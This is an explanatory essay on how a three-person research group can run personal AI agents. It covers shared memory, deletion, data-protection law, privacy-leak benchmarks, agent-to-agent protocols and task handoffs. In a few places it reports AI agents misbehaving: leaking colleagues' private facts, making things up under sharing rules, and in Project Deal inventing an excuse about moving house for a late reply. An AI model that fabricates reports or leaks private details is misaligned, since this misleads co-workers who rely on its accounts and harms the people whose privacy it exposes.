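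A correction has to reach the copies and whatever the agents derived from them. If Ruth's clinic moves from Friday to Tuesday, someone must change the shared entry, and the other agents must drop their own notes about Fridays. For the outlier rule, however, the agents should remember only the current version, while the archive keeps the old one with the date and reason for the change, in case readers question the timing.

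When a member leaves, the group should withdraw the agent's access to the shared store on the same day. If Tomas leaves, he hands over his unfinished tasks, tells his agent to delete what it learnt from the project, and confirms in writing that he has done so. The others delete personal facts about him that they no longer need and keep what they need to credit and contact him. Two days later, he can test the deletion by asking his agent about specific facts. A correct answer proves that the deletion failed. An answer of "I don't know" is only weak evidence that it worked, because Jarin and colleagues found that one way of asking could bring out facts that another did not.

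### What data-protection law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, even a note that Ruth sees patients on Fridays. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activities, but a research project isn't one. The organisation responsible, usually a university or hospital, needs a legal basis and a specific purpose for the data. It must store no more than the purpose requires, keep the data accurate and delete them when it no longer needs them. If it obtained the data from someone other than the person they describe, it must generally inform that person within a month. People can ask to see, correct or erase what the organisation holds about them, with some exceptions, including for research.

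Health data have stronger protection. An organisation may use them only under specific conditions, such as explicit consent or research with suitable safeguards. The law still applies when codes replace patients' names if someone can link the codes to the patients. A company that processes the data for the hospital needs a contract with the hospital, which Ruth's personal subscription to an AI agent is unlikely to provide. In the United States, a hospital generally needs a similar agreement before a supplier handles identifiable patient records for it. The safest rule for the group is to keep all facts about individual patients out of any agent's memory.

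Jarin and colleagues recommend that regulators apply these rights of access and deletion to agents' long-term memory, and require providers to disclose everything that can influence an agent's later behaviour. Deletion is harder once a provider has trained a model on the data. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner, under which erasure may then require retraining or deleting the model. On personal ChatGPT plans, a setting controls whether OpenAI can train on eligible conversations, whereas OpenAI doesn't train on business and university workspaces by default. Muse users should opt out of Meta's use of their data before they connect a work mailbox.

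### Ruth's medical leave

Suppose that on day 9 of the project, Ruth's agent finds an email from her hospital confirming that she will be on medical leave from day 10 to day 19. The agent needs the dates of her absence, the name of her replacement, and an instruction not to send her any work, but not the reason for her leave. The group can store what the agents need without using the word "medical" anywhere.

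| Place | What it holds | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's mailbox | The original email, in a folder her agent can't read | As long as Ruth wants |
| Ruth's private store | "Away days 10–19. Send Ruth no work requests." | Ruth confirms that she is back |
| Shared store | "Ruth away days 10–19. The hospital's data manager runs the code." | Ruth confirms that she is back |
| Mei's and Tomas's private stores | Nothing, because their agents read the shared entry | – |
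| Inferred profiles | Nothing about Ruth's health or reliability | – |
| Project archive | "The data manager ran the analysis on day 14." | As long as the group keeps its research records |

The hospital must have authorised the data manager to do this, since Ruth's agent can't appoint a substitute.

Ruth's agent may have saved the reason automatically when it read the email. Before her leave begins, she should check its memory, ask it why she will be away, and delete both the stored entry and the conversation in which she asked. An agent could still guess the reason from other facts, such as a hospital appointment in her calendar on day 10 together with the instruction to send her no work. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) is a benchmark for privacy risks of this kind, which arise across separate conversations. Ruth could mark the appointment as private or block her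 agent's access to that calendar.

The same guess would be more serious if Mei's agent stored it. Ruth may let her own agent know about her health, but if Mei's agent records "Ruth is ill", it has created possibly false health data about a colleague who can't see it.

On day 20, when Ruth is due back, the shared entry should change to "Ruth's return not confirmed", and the agents should continue to contact the data manager until Ruth herself says she is available. If the entries disappeared that day instead, the agents would treat her as back and start sending her requests, even if the hospital had extended her leave.

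## What agents may tell each other

While Ruth is on leave, the other agents know that she is away but not why, because the group agreed on the wording of the shared entry in advance. The group has not agreed in advance how to answer most requests. When Tomas's agent asks for a figure or a table, the agent receiving the request has to work out what it may reveal.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out contextual integrity in a 2004 article. On her account, whether it is proper to pass on a fact depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the condition on which the person shared it ("in confidence", for example, or "for this study only"). Changing any of these can make it improper to pass the fact on. Ruth can tell her hospital's personnel office why she is on leave, but it would be improper for the office to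 tell Mei. Goel and Gurevych (2026) point out in *Capable but Careless* that a simple list of secrets doesn't capture this, because the same item can be suitable for one recipient and not another.

Three requests from the sleep project look like this when broken into their parts:

| | Availability | Draft figure | Patient-level data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ruth's agent | Mei's agent | Ruth's agent |
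| Recipient | Mei's agent | Tomas's agent | Tomas's agent |
| Subject | Ruth | Mei, whose interpretation it shows | Individual patients |
| Type | Free and busy times | An unpublished result | Sleep readings and outcomes |
| Condition | Colleagues use it to arrange project work | Co-authors use it for this paper only | The data stay in the hospital |

The theory identifies what an agent should consider, but somebody still has to supply the norms, and colleagues may disagree about them. One department may circulate drafts freely while another treats them as confidential. The group should therefore write down the conditions for sharing the kinds of information its agents exchange most often.

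### A procedure for answering requests

An agent can turn the theory into five steps.

1. Establish the purpose. If the other agent hasn't said what it wants the information for, ask.
2. Find the least information that serves this purpose.
3. Remove any private detail attached to it.
4. Check that the recipient may have what is left. In a group channel, this means everyone who can read the channel.
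5. Send it if the answer is clearly yes and the mandate allows it, refuse if the answer is clearly no, and otherwise ask a person with the authority to decide.

The first step matters because vague requests can lead agents to overshare. Goel and Gurevych ran an automated search for everyday tasks in which agents disclosed too much. Of the 117 scenarios they kept, 75 involved an unclear instruction, such as a request to summarise a list without saying what the summary was for.

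Suppose Mei's agent asks Ruth's agent when Ruth can join the weekly call. If it explains that the call could move to Thursday at two or Friday at four, Ruth's agent only needs to answer yes or no for each time. Otherwise, Ruth's agent might send her whole calendar, including her clinics and appointments. Colleagues are allowed to know when Ruth is free, so her agent can reply without asking her. But it should never give a reason for an absence, even a harmless one. If it explained every absence except the medical ones, colleagues would soon learn that an unexplained absence was medical.

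Tomas's agent asks for the main figure to check the error bars. It needs the plotted values, but not the caption in which Mei interprets them. Mei's agent can export the plot without the caption, the comments in the file or the earlier versions. Tomas is allowed to have the values, which came from his own code. But Mei's mandate has an always-ask rule for figures, so her agent shows her the stripped version, tells her who wants it and why, and waits for her answer.

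When Tomas's agent asks for the rows behind a strange average, Ruth's agent must refuse, however good the reason. It can still help find out whether a faulty sensor explains the average. Tomas can write a check for Ruth to run at the hospital, and she can send back the conclusion.

Summary tables can also reveal one patient's reading when combined, even if none of them contains patient-level data. Suppose one table shows that 21 patients over 80 slept 7.0 hours on average, and a second, which leaves out one patient, shows an average of 6.4 hours for the other 20. The totals are 147 and 128 hours, so the missing patient slept 19 hours. Ruth's agent therefore has to compare each request with what it has already sent, and the hospital should set a minimum size for any group a table describes and for the number of patients by which two groups differ. This matters more with agents than with people,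 because an agent can send 50 slightly different requests in an afternoon.

### Confidentiality rules in research

Research adds conditions on sharing that an agent can't infer from a message or a file. A data-use agreement is a contract that states who may use a data set and for what, and it usually forbids the recipient from sharing the data or trying to identify anyone in it. An agent that opens a file covered by such an agreement typically sends the contents to its provider's servers, so the provider becomes a recipient too. If the agreement doesn't mention AI providers, Ruth should ask the hospital before she lets any agent open the file.

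Peer review is a difficult case because even explaining why an agent can't answer may reveal confidential information. Suppose Tomas is reviewing another group's manuscript, which reports that the wrist sensor is unreliable after surgery, and Mei's agent asks his agent whether anyone has tested the sensor. His agent can't pass on the result. It also can't say the answer is in a paper under review, because that would reveal that Tomas is a reviewer, and reviewers are often anonymous. It can only answer from published work. It would be safer for Tomas to store manuscripts he is reviewing where his agent can't read them. Many journals forbid reviewers to upload manuscripts to AI systems anyway, and the US National Institutes of Health has barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications since 2023.

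An embargo forbids making a result public before a set time. It is the easiest rule to automate because it depends on a date, though the agent must record the time zone and who may know the result before then.

Often no written rule covers unpublished ideas. Co-authors expect one another not to take an idea elsewhere, but if Tomas's agent suggests Mei's approach to another laboratory a month later, Tomas may not recognise where the suggestion came from. A promise to use the idea "for this paper only" offers little protection unless the agent stores each project's notes separately. A careless post to an open channel could also be expensive, because in Europe making an invention public before applying for a patent generally rules the patent out.

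### How often agents share too much

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether agents can follow such norms. It uses 265 workplace scenarios built around nine tasks, two of them academic: deciding whether a manuscript is ready to submit and whether a doctoral thesis is ready for its defence. In the manuscript task, different people know whether every author has approved the text, whether the data and code are available, and whether the funding and competing interests are declared. One person's agent has to collect the facts it needs and decide whether the manuscript is ready. A typical manuscript scenario contains about 20 facts, but the decision requires only one or two of them.

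Each fact has one label for whether it is appropriate for the task and another for which people are allowed to know it. An agent can therefore make a mistake by using a fact that its user is allowed to know but that is inappropriate for the decision, or by passing a fact to someone who isn't allowed to know it. In every scenario, the agents can reach the right decision without making either mistake.

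Gupta and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the first, a single agent serves everybody and sees everything. In the second, each person has an agent, and all messages go through a coordinator. In the third, each person's agent writes directly to the others and chooses which one to contact next. Mei, Tomas and Ruth have something close to the third arrangement. The researchers ran eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and told them to share only the absolute minimum. The table shows averages over the eight models.

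| Arrangement | Inappropriate facts shared | Restricted facts that reached a wrong person | Needed facts gathered | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared agent | 36.8% | 100% by definition | 96% | 72% |
| Coordinator | 26.4% | 15.3% | 70% | 49% |
| Peers | 19.0% | 16.3% | 57% | 53% |

Separate agents shared fewer inappropriate facts, largely because they shared less of everything. They also made fewer correct decisions.

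In the two columns on leaks, a fact counts as leaked if it leaked in any of three attempts, so the rates are higher than in a typical run. In an average run, 29.3%, 17.7% and 12.0% of inappropriate facts leaked.

Gupta and colleagues also report how often a run failed, whether by sharing an inappropriate fact, exposing a fact to the wrong person or missing a needed fact. The standard is strict, since one mistake among 20 facts counts as a failure, but no model came close to meeting it. Between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed, depending on the model and the arrangement. The shared agent fails every time by definition, but the range is the same without it. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, in the arrangement between peers, and the older Kimi-K2.5 failed every time in both arrangements with separate agents.

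### Why relevant details leak

Whether a fact leaked depended mostly on how relevant it seemed. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the shared agent, it passed on 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, 35.7% of private details attached to a needed fact, and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but should have played no part in the decision. The models seem to choose what to share by whether it helps with the task, and to neglect whether sharing it is proper. They easily left a colleague's broken engagement out of a meeting schedule, but a medical appointment is harder to leave out because it explains why somebody can't come.

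In one scenario, an operations manager has to schedule a meeting between two colleagues, Eli and Parker. Eli has a cancer treatment during one possible slot and a legal consultation during another, and a medical condition makes one of the rooms unsuitable. The manager needs to know only which slot and room suit Eli. All three arrangements produced the right schedule. The shared agent listed the cancer treatment among the facts it had gathered. With a coordinator, Eli's agent wrote that he had a medical appointment. When the agents worked as peers, Eli's agent mentioned only "prior commitments", but it still attributed his choice of room to a medical condition. The final schedule then referred to "an attendee accessibility need" without naming anyone, but with only two attendees, Parker would know the need was Eli's.

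In a research group, agents are therefore most likely to leak facts that bear on the work. When Mei's agent sends a figure, it is unlikely to mention her holiday plans, but much more likely to add her interpretation, because that explains the figure.

Labelling the private details as sensitive hardly helped. On a task of assigning work to software engineers, the label reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of inappropriate sharing from 18.0% to 16.5%. Supplying a clean version of the fact, such as "unavailable from ten to eleven", reduced the rate to 4.9%, and the agent still gathered as many of the facts it needed. Gupta and colleagues call this an idealised condition because someone must know in advance which version is clean. A small group can prepare clean versions of the facts it exchanges most often, as Ruth did when she wrote the entry about her leave.

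### Memory and filters

Giving the agents memory changed how restricted facts leaked but did not stop the leaks. Between peers, GPT-5.6 Sol gathered 53.9% of the needed facts without memory and 66.9% when each agent had both a private store and a shared one. The agents sent far fewer messages (3.1 per run instead of 12.9), and inappropriate sharing fell slightly, from 9.2% to 7.7%. But the proportion of restricted facts that reached someone unauthorized rose from 13.4% to 33.9%, almost entirely through the shared store. With private stores alone, that proportion stayed at 13.4%, and the agents gathered fewer needed facts.

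The agents chose what to write in the shared store and were told to leave out anything doubtful, so the result strongly supports the rule that users approve entries from private sources. The experiment covers only single tasks and doesn't measure how leaks accumulate over months of use.

An output filter checks or rewrites a message before it leaves the agent. Gupta and colleagues tested two. PrivacyChecker lists each flow of information in a message by its sender, recipient, subject, type and condition, checks whether the flow is appropriate, and removes or generalises what isn't. Privasis is a small model that rewrites the text according to written instructions. With one shared agent, each filter reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of inappropriate sharing from 24.8% to about 6%. But the share of needed facts that remained also fell, from 97.0% without a filter to 77.9% with PrivacyChecker and 74.6%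 with Privasis.

That comparison may overstate how much the filters helped. Elsewhere in the paper, on a smaller sample of 36 scenarios, the same model without a filter shared only 6.5% of inappropriate facts and gathered 81.4% of the needed ones. The filter tests also used a smaller sample. If it was the same sample, the filters made almost no difference.

Privacy filters did little for agents that wrote to one another directly. With PrivacyChecker, the leak rate was 8.4% instead of 9.2%, while the share of needed facts that agents passed on fell from 53.9% to 45.1%. With Privasis, given a general instruction to remove unnecessary private details, that share fell to 26.6%. A filter has to make the same judgement that the agent got wrong, usually with less knowledge of the situation. A research group would probably gain more from blocking particular files and column names, which requires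 no judgement.

### How far to trust these rates

The scenarios are synthetic, and nobody in them tries to trick an agent or has a reason to withhold information. The results therefore don't show how agents would deal with a co-author who also works with a competitor. All the agents in a run also use the same model, whereas Mei, Tomas and Ruth may each use a different one.

Other models judged whether a fact appeared in a text, and they agreed with human judges 88.7% of the time. The benchmark's labels for appropriateness are also debatable. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 86.5% of the labels and were more permissive than the benchmark in 80 of the 81 disagreements, so they considered some of the leaks acceptable. They reviewed only labels from the three information-technology tasks, not those for manuscripts and theses.

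The amount agents leak also depends heavily on the scenarios. Gupta and colleagues adapted part of another benchmark, *AgentSocialBench* (2026), and ran both the adapted scenarios and their own task of assigning work to engineers with Claude Sonnet 5. Without a privacy instruction, the model shared 13% of the inappropriate facts in the adapted scenarios and 88% in the engineering task. With the instruction, it shared one fact in the adapted scenarios and 11% in the engineering task. A group therefore can't use any of these numbers to predict how much its own agents will leak. The order of the risks is more dependable, because task-relevant details leaked far more than unrelated ones in all three arrangements.

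### Agents with separate owners

Gupta and colleagues had in mind a company whose employees share one system. In four other benchmarks, each agent acts for its own user, which is closer to a collaboration between institutions.

The June version of *MAGPIE* (2025) has 158 tasks in which agents must agree on a solution while each holds private information. Averaged over all models, the agents reached agreement in 51% of tasks and satisfied 29.7% of the constraints on a solution. In tasks where they leaked no more than 10% of the private information, the figures were 10.8% and 6.3%. The October version, *MAGPIE* (2025), has 200 negotiations in areas that include academic admissions, and its design helps explain these lower figures. Its tasks require private information, and each is solvable once the agents know what the others know. The figures therefore show that agents can't agree while hiding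 the facts on which agreement depends. They don't show that withholding private details reduces agreement when those details are unnecessary. They also don't show that leaking caused the success, since agents that gave up early would have leaked little and agreed on little.

*PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents that have different owners and work towards a shared goal under explicit rules, such as generalising or masking certain details. The rules made the agents work together substantially less well, and the result depended more on the agent that started the exchange than on its partner. Some agents broke the rules early on, and others made their messages too general to be of much use. In some cases the rules led agents to make things up, which may be the worst of the three failures for research. If Ruth's agent can't give a number, it has to say so, because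 an invented one could end up in the paper.

*MuPPET* (2026) tests how an assistant with private knowledge of its user writes one message that several people will read. The preceding conversation is scripted, so the benchmark doesn't cover exchanges between agents. But groups that connect their agents through Slack will face the same problem, because a message there has to be suitable for everyone in the channel, including a student who joined last week.

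*AgentSocialBench* covers seven kinds of interaction between people's agents. Agents kept leaking information when they coordinated across users, even with explicit instructions to protect it. Teaching agents to put private details in more general terms made them discuss those details more, which the paper calls the "abstraction paradox". This seems to conflict with the finding that a clean version of a fact reduces leaks. However, that finding comes from a different setting, with one shared agent on a single task, and *AgentSocialBench* is still a work in progress. Until the conflict is resolved, a group can avoid the problem by giving the agent the clean version and keeping the original where the agent can't read it.

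### The case for sharing more

Saying as little as possible would still be a mistake in research, because people repeat work or do it inconsistently when they lack context. Suppose the hospital replaced its wrist sensors in March. Nobody has any reason to keep this secret, but Ruth's agent has been told to leave out anything doubtful and doesn't mention it. Tomas's agent finds a jump in the averages and spends two days modelling it as a seasonal effect, and Mei's agent writes a paragraph about winter sleep.

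The experiments support this worry. Between peers, the strictest privacy instruction reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's inappropriate sharing from 31.8% to 10.3%, but the agent then gathered only 50.1% of the needed facts, down from 67.7%. In the manuscript task, the eight models gathered between 26% and 73% of the needed facts when peers had to ask one another, compared with at least 95% when one agent saw everything. Part of that shortfall comes from agents asking the wrong colleague or not asking at all. An agent that never learns that a co-author hasn't approved the text may declare the paper ready.

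Agents can share information selectively. Goel and Gurevych found that agents about equally good at including what a message required differed greatly in how often they disclosed things they should have withheld. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81.2% of scenarios and disclosed something it should have withheld in 13.7%. For Qwen-3.6-Max, the figures were 82.1% and 97.4%. The study's search selected scenarios that cause leaks, so these rates overstate how often agents leak in everyday use, and newer models have since overtaken both. But the comparison still shows that an agent can be useful without oversharing. Three simple mitigations they tested also reduced the leak rate by 33 to 36 percentage points in runs where the agents attempted the task, while the agents included more of what the messages required.

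A group can make selective sharing easier by agreeing on a list of what its agents should share automatically. For the sleep project, the list might include changes to the sensors or the code, decisions and the reasons for them, failed analyses, file versions and deadlines. If equipment changes are on the list, Ruth's agent doesn't have to decide whether the new sensors are confidential.

When an agent holds back something that affects a colleague's work, it should normally say so. If it tells Tomas, "I can't share the rows, but Ruth can run a check," he knows whom to ask, whereas if it stays silent he may assume that the rows contain nothing unusual. The exceptions are cases such as anonymous peer review, where admitting that the agent is withholding something would reveal what it is.

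## Dividing and coordinating tasks between agents

When the agents learn that the hospital replaced its wrist sensors in March, somebody has to find out whether the change affected the data. No agent can do this alone, because Tomas maintains the code and only Ruth can run it on the patients' readings. When the agents hand work to each other, they have to make clear who has agreed to do what and which person still has to make a decision.

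### From request to acceptance

The exchange takes six kinds of message, whether the agents send them through a protocol or post them in a Slack channel.

| Message | What it must contain | In the sensor check |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The purpose, the result wanted, the user it is for, the deadline and what depends on it | "Mei needs to know whether the new sensors changed average sleep. Please compare the months before and after March by day 7, because the analysis plan depends on it." |
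| Acceptance or refusal | The person who will answer for the task and any conditions, or the reason for refusing and who could help instead | "Tomas accepts for day 7, if Ruth can run the code by day 6." |
| Division | Each part, with its owner, its deadline and what it waits for | "Code: Tomas's agent, day 4. Run at the hospital: Ruth, day 6. Comparison: Tomas's agent, day 7." |
| Progress report | What is finished, whether the deadline still holds, and whom the work is waiting for | "The code is ready. Waiting for Ruth." |
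| Result | The answer, the evidence and the open doubts | "Average sleep was 7.1 hours before March and 6.6 after. Code version 12, run by Ruth on day 6. The later patients were also older." |
| Human acceptance | Who accepts which version, for what purpose, and what remains open | "Mei accepts this result for planning the analysis. Whether age explains the difference is open." |

The purpose of a request is easy to leave out. If Mei's agent asked only for two averages, Tomas's agent would have no reason to mention the patients' ages. Because Mei's agent also said what the averages are for, Tomas's agent can see that age might explain the difference.

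Silence doesn't count as acceptance. A quick refusal is more useful to Mei than a vague yes because it leaves her time to ask someone else. The deadline needs a stated reason so that, if Ruth can't run the code by day 6, Tomas can judge whether to delay the plan or write it without the comparison.

Evidence means something another person can check, such as a code version that lets Tomas repeat the comparison. A statement that the agent "verified the result" isn't enough. Any doubts about the result have to be recorded with it. Otherwise Mei's agent may write in the methods section that the new sensors record less sleep, and nobody will remember that this was only one of two explanations.

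Mei's acceptance means that the result answers her question. Tomas still answers for the code. (If people had to accept every small result, they would soon hold up the work.)

### What Agent2Agent supplies

Agent2Agent, the standard for passing tasks between agents, reached version 1.0 in March 2026, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). AGNTCY builds identity software for agents, so it has a stake in the gaps it describes, but the published data formats support its account.

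The standard gives each task an identifier and a state. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines states for tasks that are under way, completed, failed or cancelled, and for those an agent has refused. Two other states mark an interruption: "input-required" when the agent needs more input from the user, and "auth-required" when it needs to prove its identity or get permission. A finished task can't restart. A2A Project's *Life of a Task* explains that a revision is a new request, which can refer to the old one. This suits research because the version Mei accepted can't change afterwards.

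According to the Agentic AI Foundation, each agent can read a description of what the other does, but can't see its tools, memory, model or plan. This protects private stores. It also means that Mei's agent can't look up how Tomas's agent reached a result, so Tomas's agent has to include the evidence in its message.

In the A2A standard, as documented in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a message has fields for identifiers, the sender's role, the content and optional metadata, but none for purpose, owner, deadline or doubts. The group can put these in the text or the metadata, as long as all its agents use the same format.

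"Input-required" also does not guarantee that a human will decide how the work continues. It shows only that the work has stopped. A message with the role "user" comes from whichever program requested the work, which can be another agent. If Tomas's agent asks which months to compare, Mei's agent can answer without Mei ever seeing the question.

A permission request can also end up with someone who can't grant it. Suppose Mei starts a task, and Tomas's agent passes the hospital run to Ruth's agent, which lacks permission to start it. Ruth's agent can mark its task as auth-required, Tomas's agent can do the same with its own, and the request travels back along the chain to Mei, who can't grant access to hospital data. Passing the request back works in AGNTCY's example because the engineer who asks agents to repair a slow checkout system can also approve the repair. In a collaboration, the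 agent should ask whoever has authority over the data, even if that person isn't in the chain.

The standard doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. Under the current working draft, agents can't assume that an approval extends to later messages on the same task. AGNTCY proposes a digital permission that names the task, the action and an expiry time, but its software doesn't issue one yet. AGNTCY also points out that the person who approves needs to see both the original purpose and the specific action, because neither is enough to judge by on its own. The group can therefore write out its approvals in full, for example, "The hospital's data office approves one run of code version 12, to compare average sleep before and after March, until day 8."

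### What the Model Context Protocol supplies

The Model Context Protocol connects an agent to tools, such as a program that runs Tomas's code on the hospital's server. In the July 2026 specification, a tool that needs a confirmation or a missing detail returns the status "input_required" with its questions. The agent's software then repeats the call with the answers, according to the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Supabase, which makes database tools, wants to use this to ask users before running a query that deletes data.

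For long jobs, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension can keep a task open while it waits for an answer. A task can have a limited lifetime, after which the server may mark it as failed and delete it. In the specification's example of a task that asks the user a question, the lifetime is one hour. If Ruth gets a question just before an afternoon clinic, the task could expire before she reads it, so the group should set lifetimes that allow for people's working days. The server has to acknowledge a request to cancel a task, but it doesn't have to stop the work. If Tomas finds an error in the code and cancels the run, he should still expect results to arrive, and he needs to discard them.

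The protocol also doesn't ensure that a person answers. In its Python library, the programmer supplies a function that handles the tool's questions, either by showing them to the user or by answering them automatically. If the programmer leaves it out, the call fails with an error, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi round trip*. This is inconvenient but safe, because the call doesn't go ahead without an answer. The group should test its own software with a harmless tool that asks for confirmation, and check whose screen the question appears on.

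### Peers, a coordinator or a shared workspace

Agents can write to one another directly, send everything through a coordinator, or work from a shared list of tasks and results.

| Arrangement | Speed | Visibility | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | Fast between two agents, slow when several have to agree | Each pair sees only its own exchange | Two pairs make incompatible decisions |
| Coordinator | Few messages, but all of them wait for the coordinator | The coordinator sees everything, and the others see what it passes on | All work stops if it fails, and its misunderstandings reach everyone |
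| Shared workspace | Agents can work at the same time, but have to check for changes | Everyone sees the same record | A wrong entry misleads everyone, or two agents start the same task |

Larger groups of agents are harder to keep consistent because n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Three agents form three pairs, while ten form 45. How the agents are arranged also affects what information leaks. In the workplace tests, the shared store was the part most vulnerable to leaks.

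*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested coordination between agents that could each see only their own user's calendar. In each of 90 tasks, five agents had to schedule five meetings, one after another, in 16 time slots, with three participants per meeting. The calendars were mostly full, so the agents often had to move existing errands. In half of the tasks, moving some errands carried a higher penalty than moving others. The table shows the results for that half, with two conventional scheduling programs for comparison. "Avoidable cost" is the total penalty beyond that of the best possible schedule.

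| | Meetings arranged | Avoidable cost | Messages per participant and meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program in which everyone sends their costs to one initiator | 100% | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| Program that exchanges only proposals and replies | 63% | 3.64 | 7.3 |
| Seven language models | 77–84% | 0.24–1.49 | 3.2–3.8 |

The program with a central initiator was the most reliable and needed the fewest messages. But it also had the fullest information, so the comparison doesn't show how much the central initiator helped. A third program arranged 99% of the meetings without sending full lists of costs, although it revealed about twice as much about people's calendars. For the weekly call, Mei, Tomas and Ruth would do better with an ordinary scheduling tool than with a conversation between their agents.

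The models' results are more informative about work that no such tool can divide. Sending more messages didn't reliably lead to schedules with lower avoidable costs. GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick both arranged about 77% of the meetings and revealed less about their users' calendars than the other models. Yet GPT-5.4 Mini had the highest avoidable cost (1.49) and distributed it least evenly, while Llama had the lowest (0.24) and distributed it most evenly. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own costs or constraints far less often than the other models, 6.3% compared with 29.2%. The other agents therefore couldn't take them into account.

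The instructions forbade agents to share their exact costs and allowed them to describe difficulty only in words, so GPT-5.4 Mini may have followed this rule more strictly. The measure of leakage is also approximate, because it relies on the agents' own reports of what they learnt about one another's calendars. Still, an agent can say that a task would be difficult for its user without saying why. If Ruth's agent writes, "Ruth can run the code on day 6, but day 5 would be much easier," the others can plan around her without learning about her clinics. No agent in the experiment revealed what an appointment was for.

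A group of three can keep tasks, results and decisions in a shared workspace and use direct messages for small questions. Any decision made in a direct message should go into the workspace the same day.

### Stemma

Cosme Llópez proposes a shared workspace for mathematics groups in which each member brings their own agent. The prototype, Stemma, was first released in October 2026. A small server stores the group's conversations and coordinates its work, while the agents run on their users' machines and subscriptions. When one member's request would run on another member's machine, the machine's owner must first approve it, either once or for a set period. Longer tasks produce proposed changes to the group's files, which a person must approve.

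Requiring the machine owner's approval is a sensible default, since the owner bears the cost and the security risk. But that approval doesn't settle whether the work is worth doing or whether the person asking may have the result. If Ruth lent the group a hospital computer, her approval would cover at most the use of the machine.

The design also keeps disagreements visible. In the paper's example, Ada posts a conjecture with a sketch of a proof. Claude objects that the sketch skips a step, and Codex replies that nothing is missing, because the step is a known result. Both replies stay in the thread, each with a permanent address. Bob, the other member, reads them and suggests giving the step its own proof in the group's notes. A summary of the agents' joint view would have hidden the step that needed work.

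The example is synthetic, and both the results and the agents' replies were prepared by hand, so it demonstrates the interface but not how well agents use it. Because both agents act for Ada and the work runs on her own machines, the example doesn't show one member approving another's request or agents with different users disagreeing.

Much of the proposal has not been built yet. Stemma has no explicit step for moving private material into the shared record, no agents or budgets that belong to the group, no general system for extensions, no support for institutions with large shared computers, and no network linking different groups' libraries. It also has no defence yet against hostile instructions in messages. A group could adopt the rules about approval and disagreement today without using the software.

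### Unequal agents in Project Deal

Agents that divide work also negotiate, and some negotiate better than others. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes four parallel runs of the company's market for used goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, and the deals from one of these runs were real. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

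In the mixed runs, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Anthropic estimates that, for the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

The participants barely noticed the difference between the models, rating the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 preferred what they got with Haiku. If none of them had a real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically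 significant difference to its chance of selling or to the prices.

Most decisions about a paper are unlike negotiating a price. In the market, every extra dollar for the seller came from the buyer, while Mei and Tomas both lose if the analysis is wrong. They also have months to notice a bad arrangement and change it. The agents in the market never consulted their users once trading began, and Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents that way. The experiment therefore can't show how often research agents would divide work unfairly.

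A gap in strength between agents matters more for tedious work, because the work one person avoids falls to the other. Suppose Tomas's university pays for a stronger agent than Mei's does. Over four weeks, Mei might end up with most of the reference checks and reformatting, even though each exchange looked reasonable. The people in the market couldn't detect this kind of imbalance from individual deals, so Mei and Tomas should review the task list once a week and compare the total hours each has spent.

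Project Deal also shows why progress reports need evidence. One agent explained a late reply by writing that it had been busy moving into a new home, and Anthropic suspects that it was imitating a person. If a research agent invented a server failure to explain a late analysis, a co-author might plan around a problem that never happened.

### Agreeing on an outlier rule

On day 7, Tomas's agent posts a draft analysis plan that would exclude any patient whose sleep reading is more than three standard deviations from the mean. With a mean of 7 hours and a standard deviation of 2, that removes anyone recorded as sleeping less than 1 hour or more than 13. Mei's agent, whose mandate requires it to report doubts, tells Mei and Tomas that the sickest patients may really sleep 15 hours a day.

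The agents first work out where they disagree. Both would exclude a reading if the log shows that the sensor was off the patient's wrist. They differ only over extreme readings from sensors that were apparently working. Tomas's agent suspects that these sensors also fail in ways the log doesn't record.

Next they ask Ruth how many patients this affects. She has to count them without looking at who returned to hospital, so that the results can't influence the choice of rule. She finds that 40 of the 600 patients have extreme readings, and that the sensor was off the wrist for 28 of them. The agents therefore disagree about 12 patients.

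Compromising by excluding readings beyond four standard deviations instead of three wouldn't answer either agent's objection. Splitting the difference works for a price, as when two agents in Project Deal started at $55 and $75 and settled on $65 for the bicycle. The group also shouldn't be reassured if one agent gives way, because it may have been persuaded for a bad reason, and if both use the same model, they may share the same blind spot.

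No further count will settle whether the 12 readings are real, so the agents stop and mark the task as waiting for Tomas, who answers for the analysis. They send him one question and copy it to Mei:

"Should the main analysis include 12 patients who had extreme readings while wearing their wrist sensors? Tomas's agent would exclude them, because the sensors may fail in ways the log doesn't show. Mei's agent would include them, because very ill patients may sleep this long. Nobody has looked at these patients' outcomes. We need your decision by day 9, because Ruth's leave starts on day 10."

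Tomas decides to keep the 12 patients in the main analysis and to run a second analysis without them. The paper will report both. The agents record his decision, his reasons and the objection from his own agent, and all three authors approve the dated plan before anyone runs the analysis.

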